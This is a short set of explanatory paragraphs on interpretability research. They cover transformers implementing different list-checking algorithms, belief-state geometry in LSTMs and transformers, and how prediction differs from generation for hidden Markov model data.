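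Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built an example of networks that behave alike but use different mechanisms. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. To tell the algorithms apart, they measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's, and whether networks with the same algorithm matched better than networks with different ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

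Two networks can compute similar activations in different ways. The LSTM and the transformer trained on Mess3 have nearly the same belief geometry, but the LSTM updates its state one letter at a time, while the transformer has to assemble its belief from earlier positions through attention. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes this assembly as moving information within the triangle of beliefs.

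The orbit and the belief state are compatible because they come from different tasks. A predictor has to respond to symbols, and two networks that read the same text should reach the same belief state. The generator reads no symbols, and noise is its only source of randomness. A language model that writes text falls between the two because it samples each word at random and then reads that word as its next input. It could keep a belief state while writing without needing an internal circuit to turn noise into jumps.

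All these networks are small, and their data sources are much simpler than language. The HMMs that Torre and colleagues used have symmetrical transitions and at most three outputs. They report that preliminary work on natural animal behaviour suggests the same mechanism. Researchers could compare prediction and generation directly by training the same ReLU network on one HMM twice, once for each task, and looking for beliefs and kick units in both trained networks.
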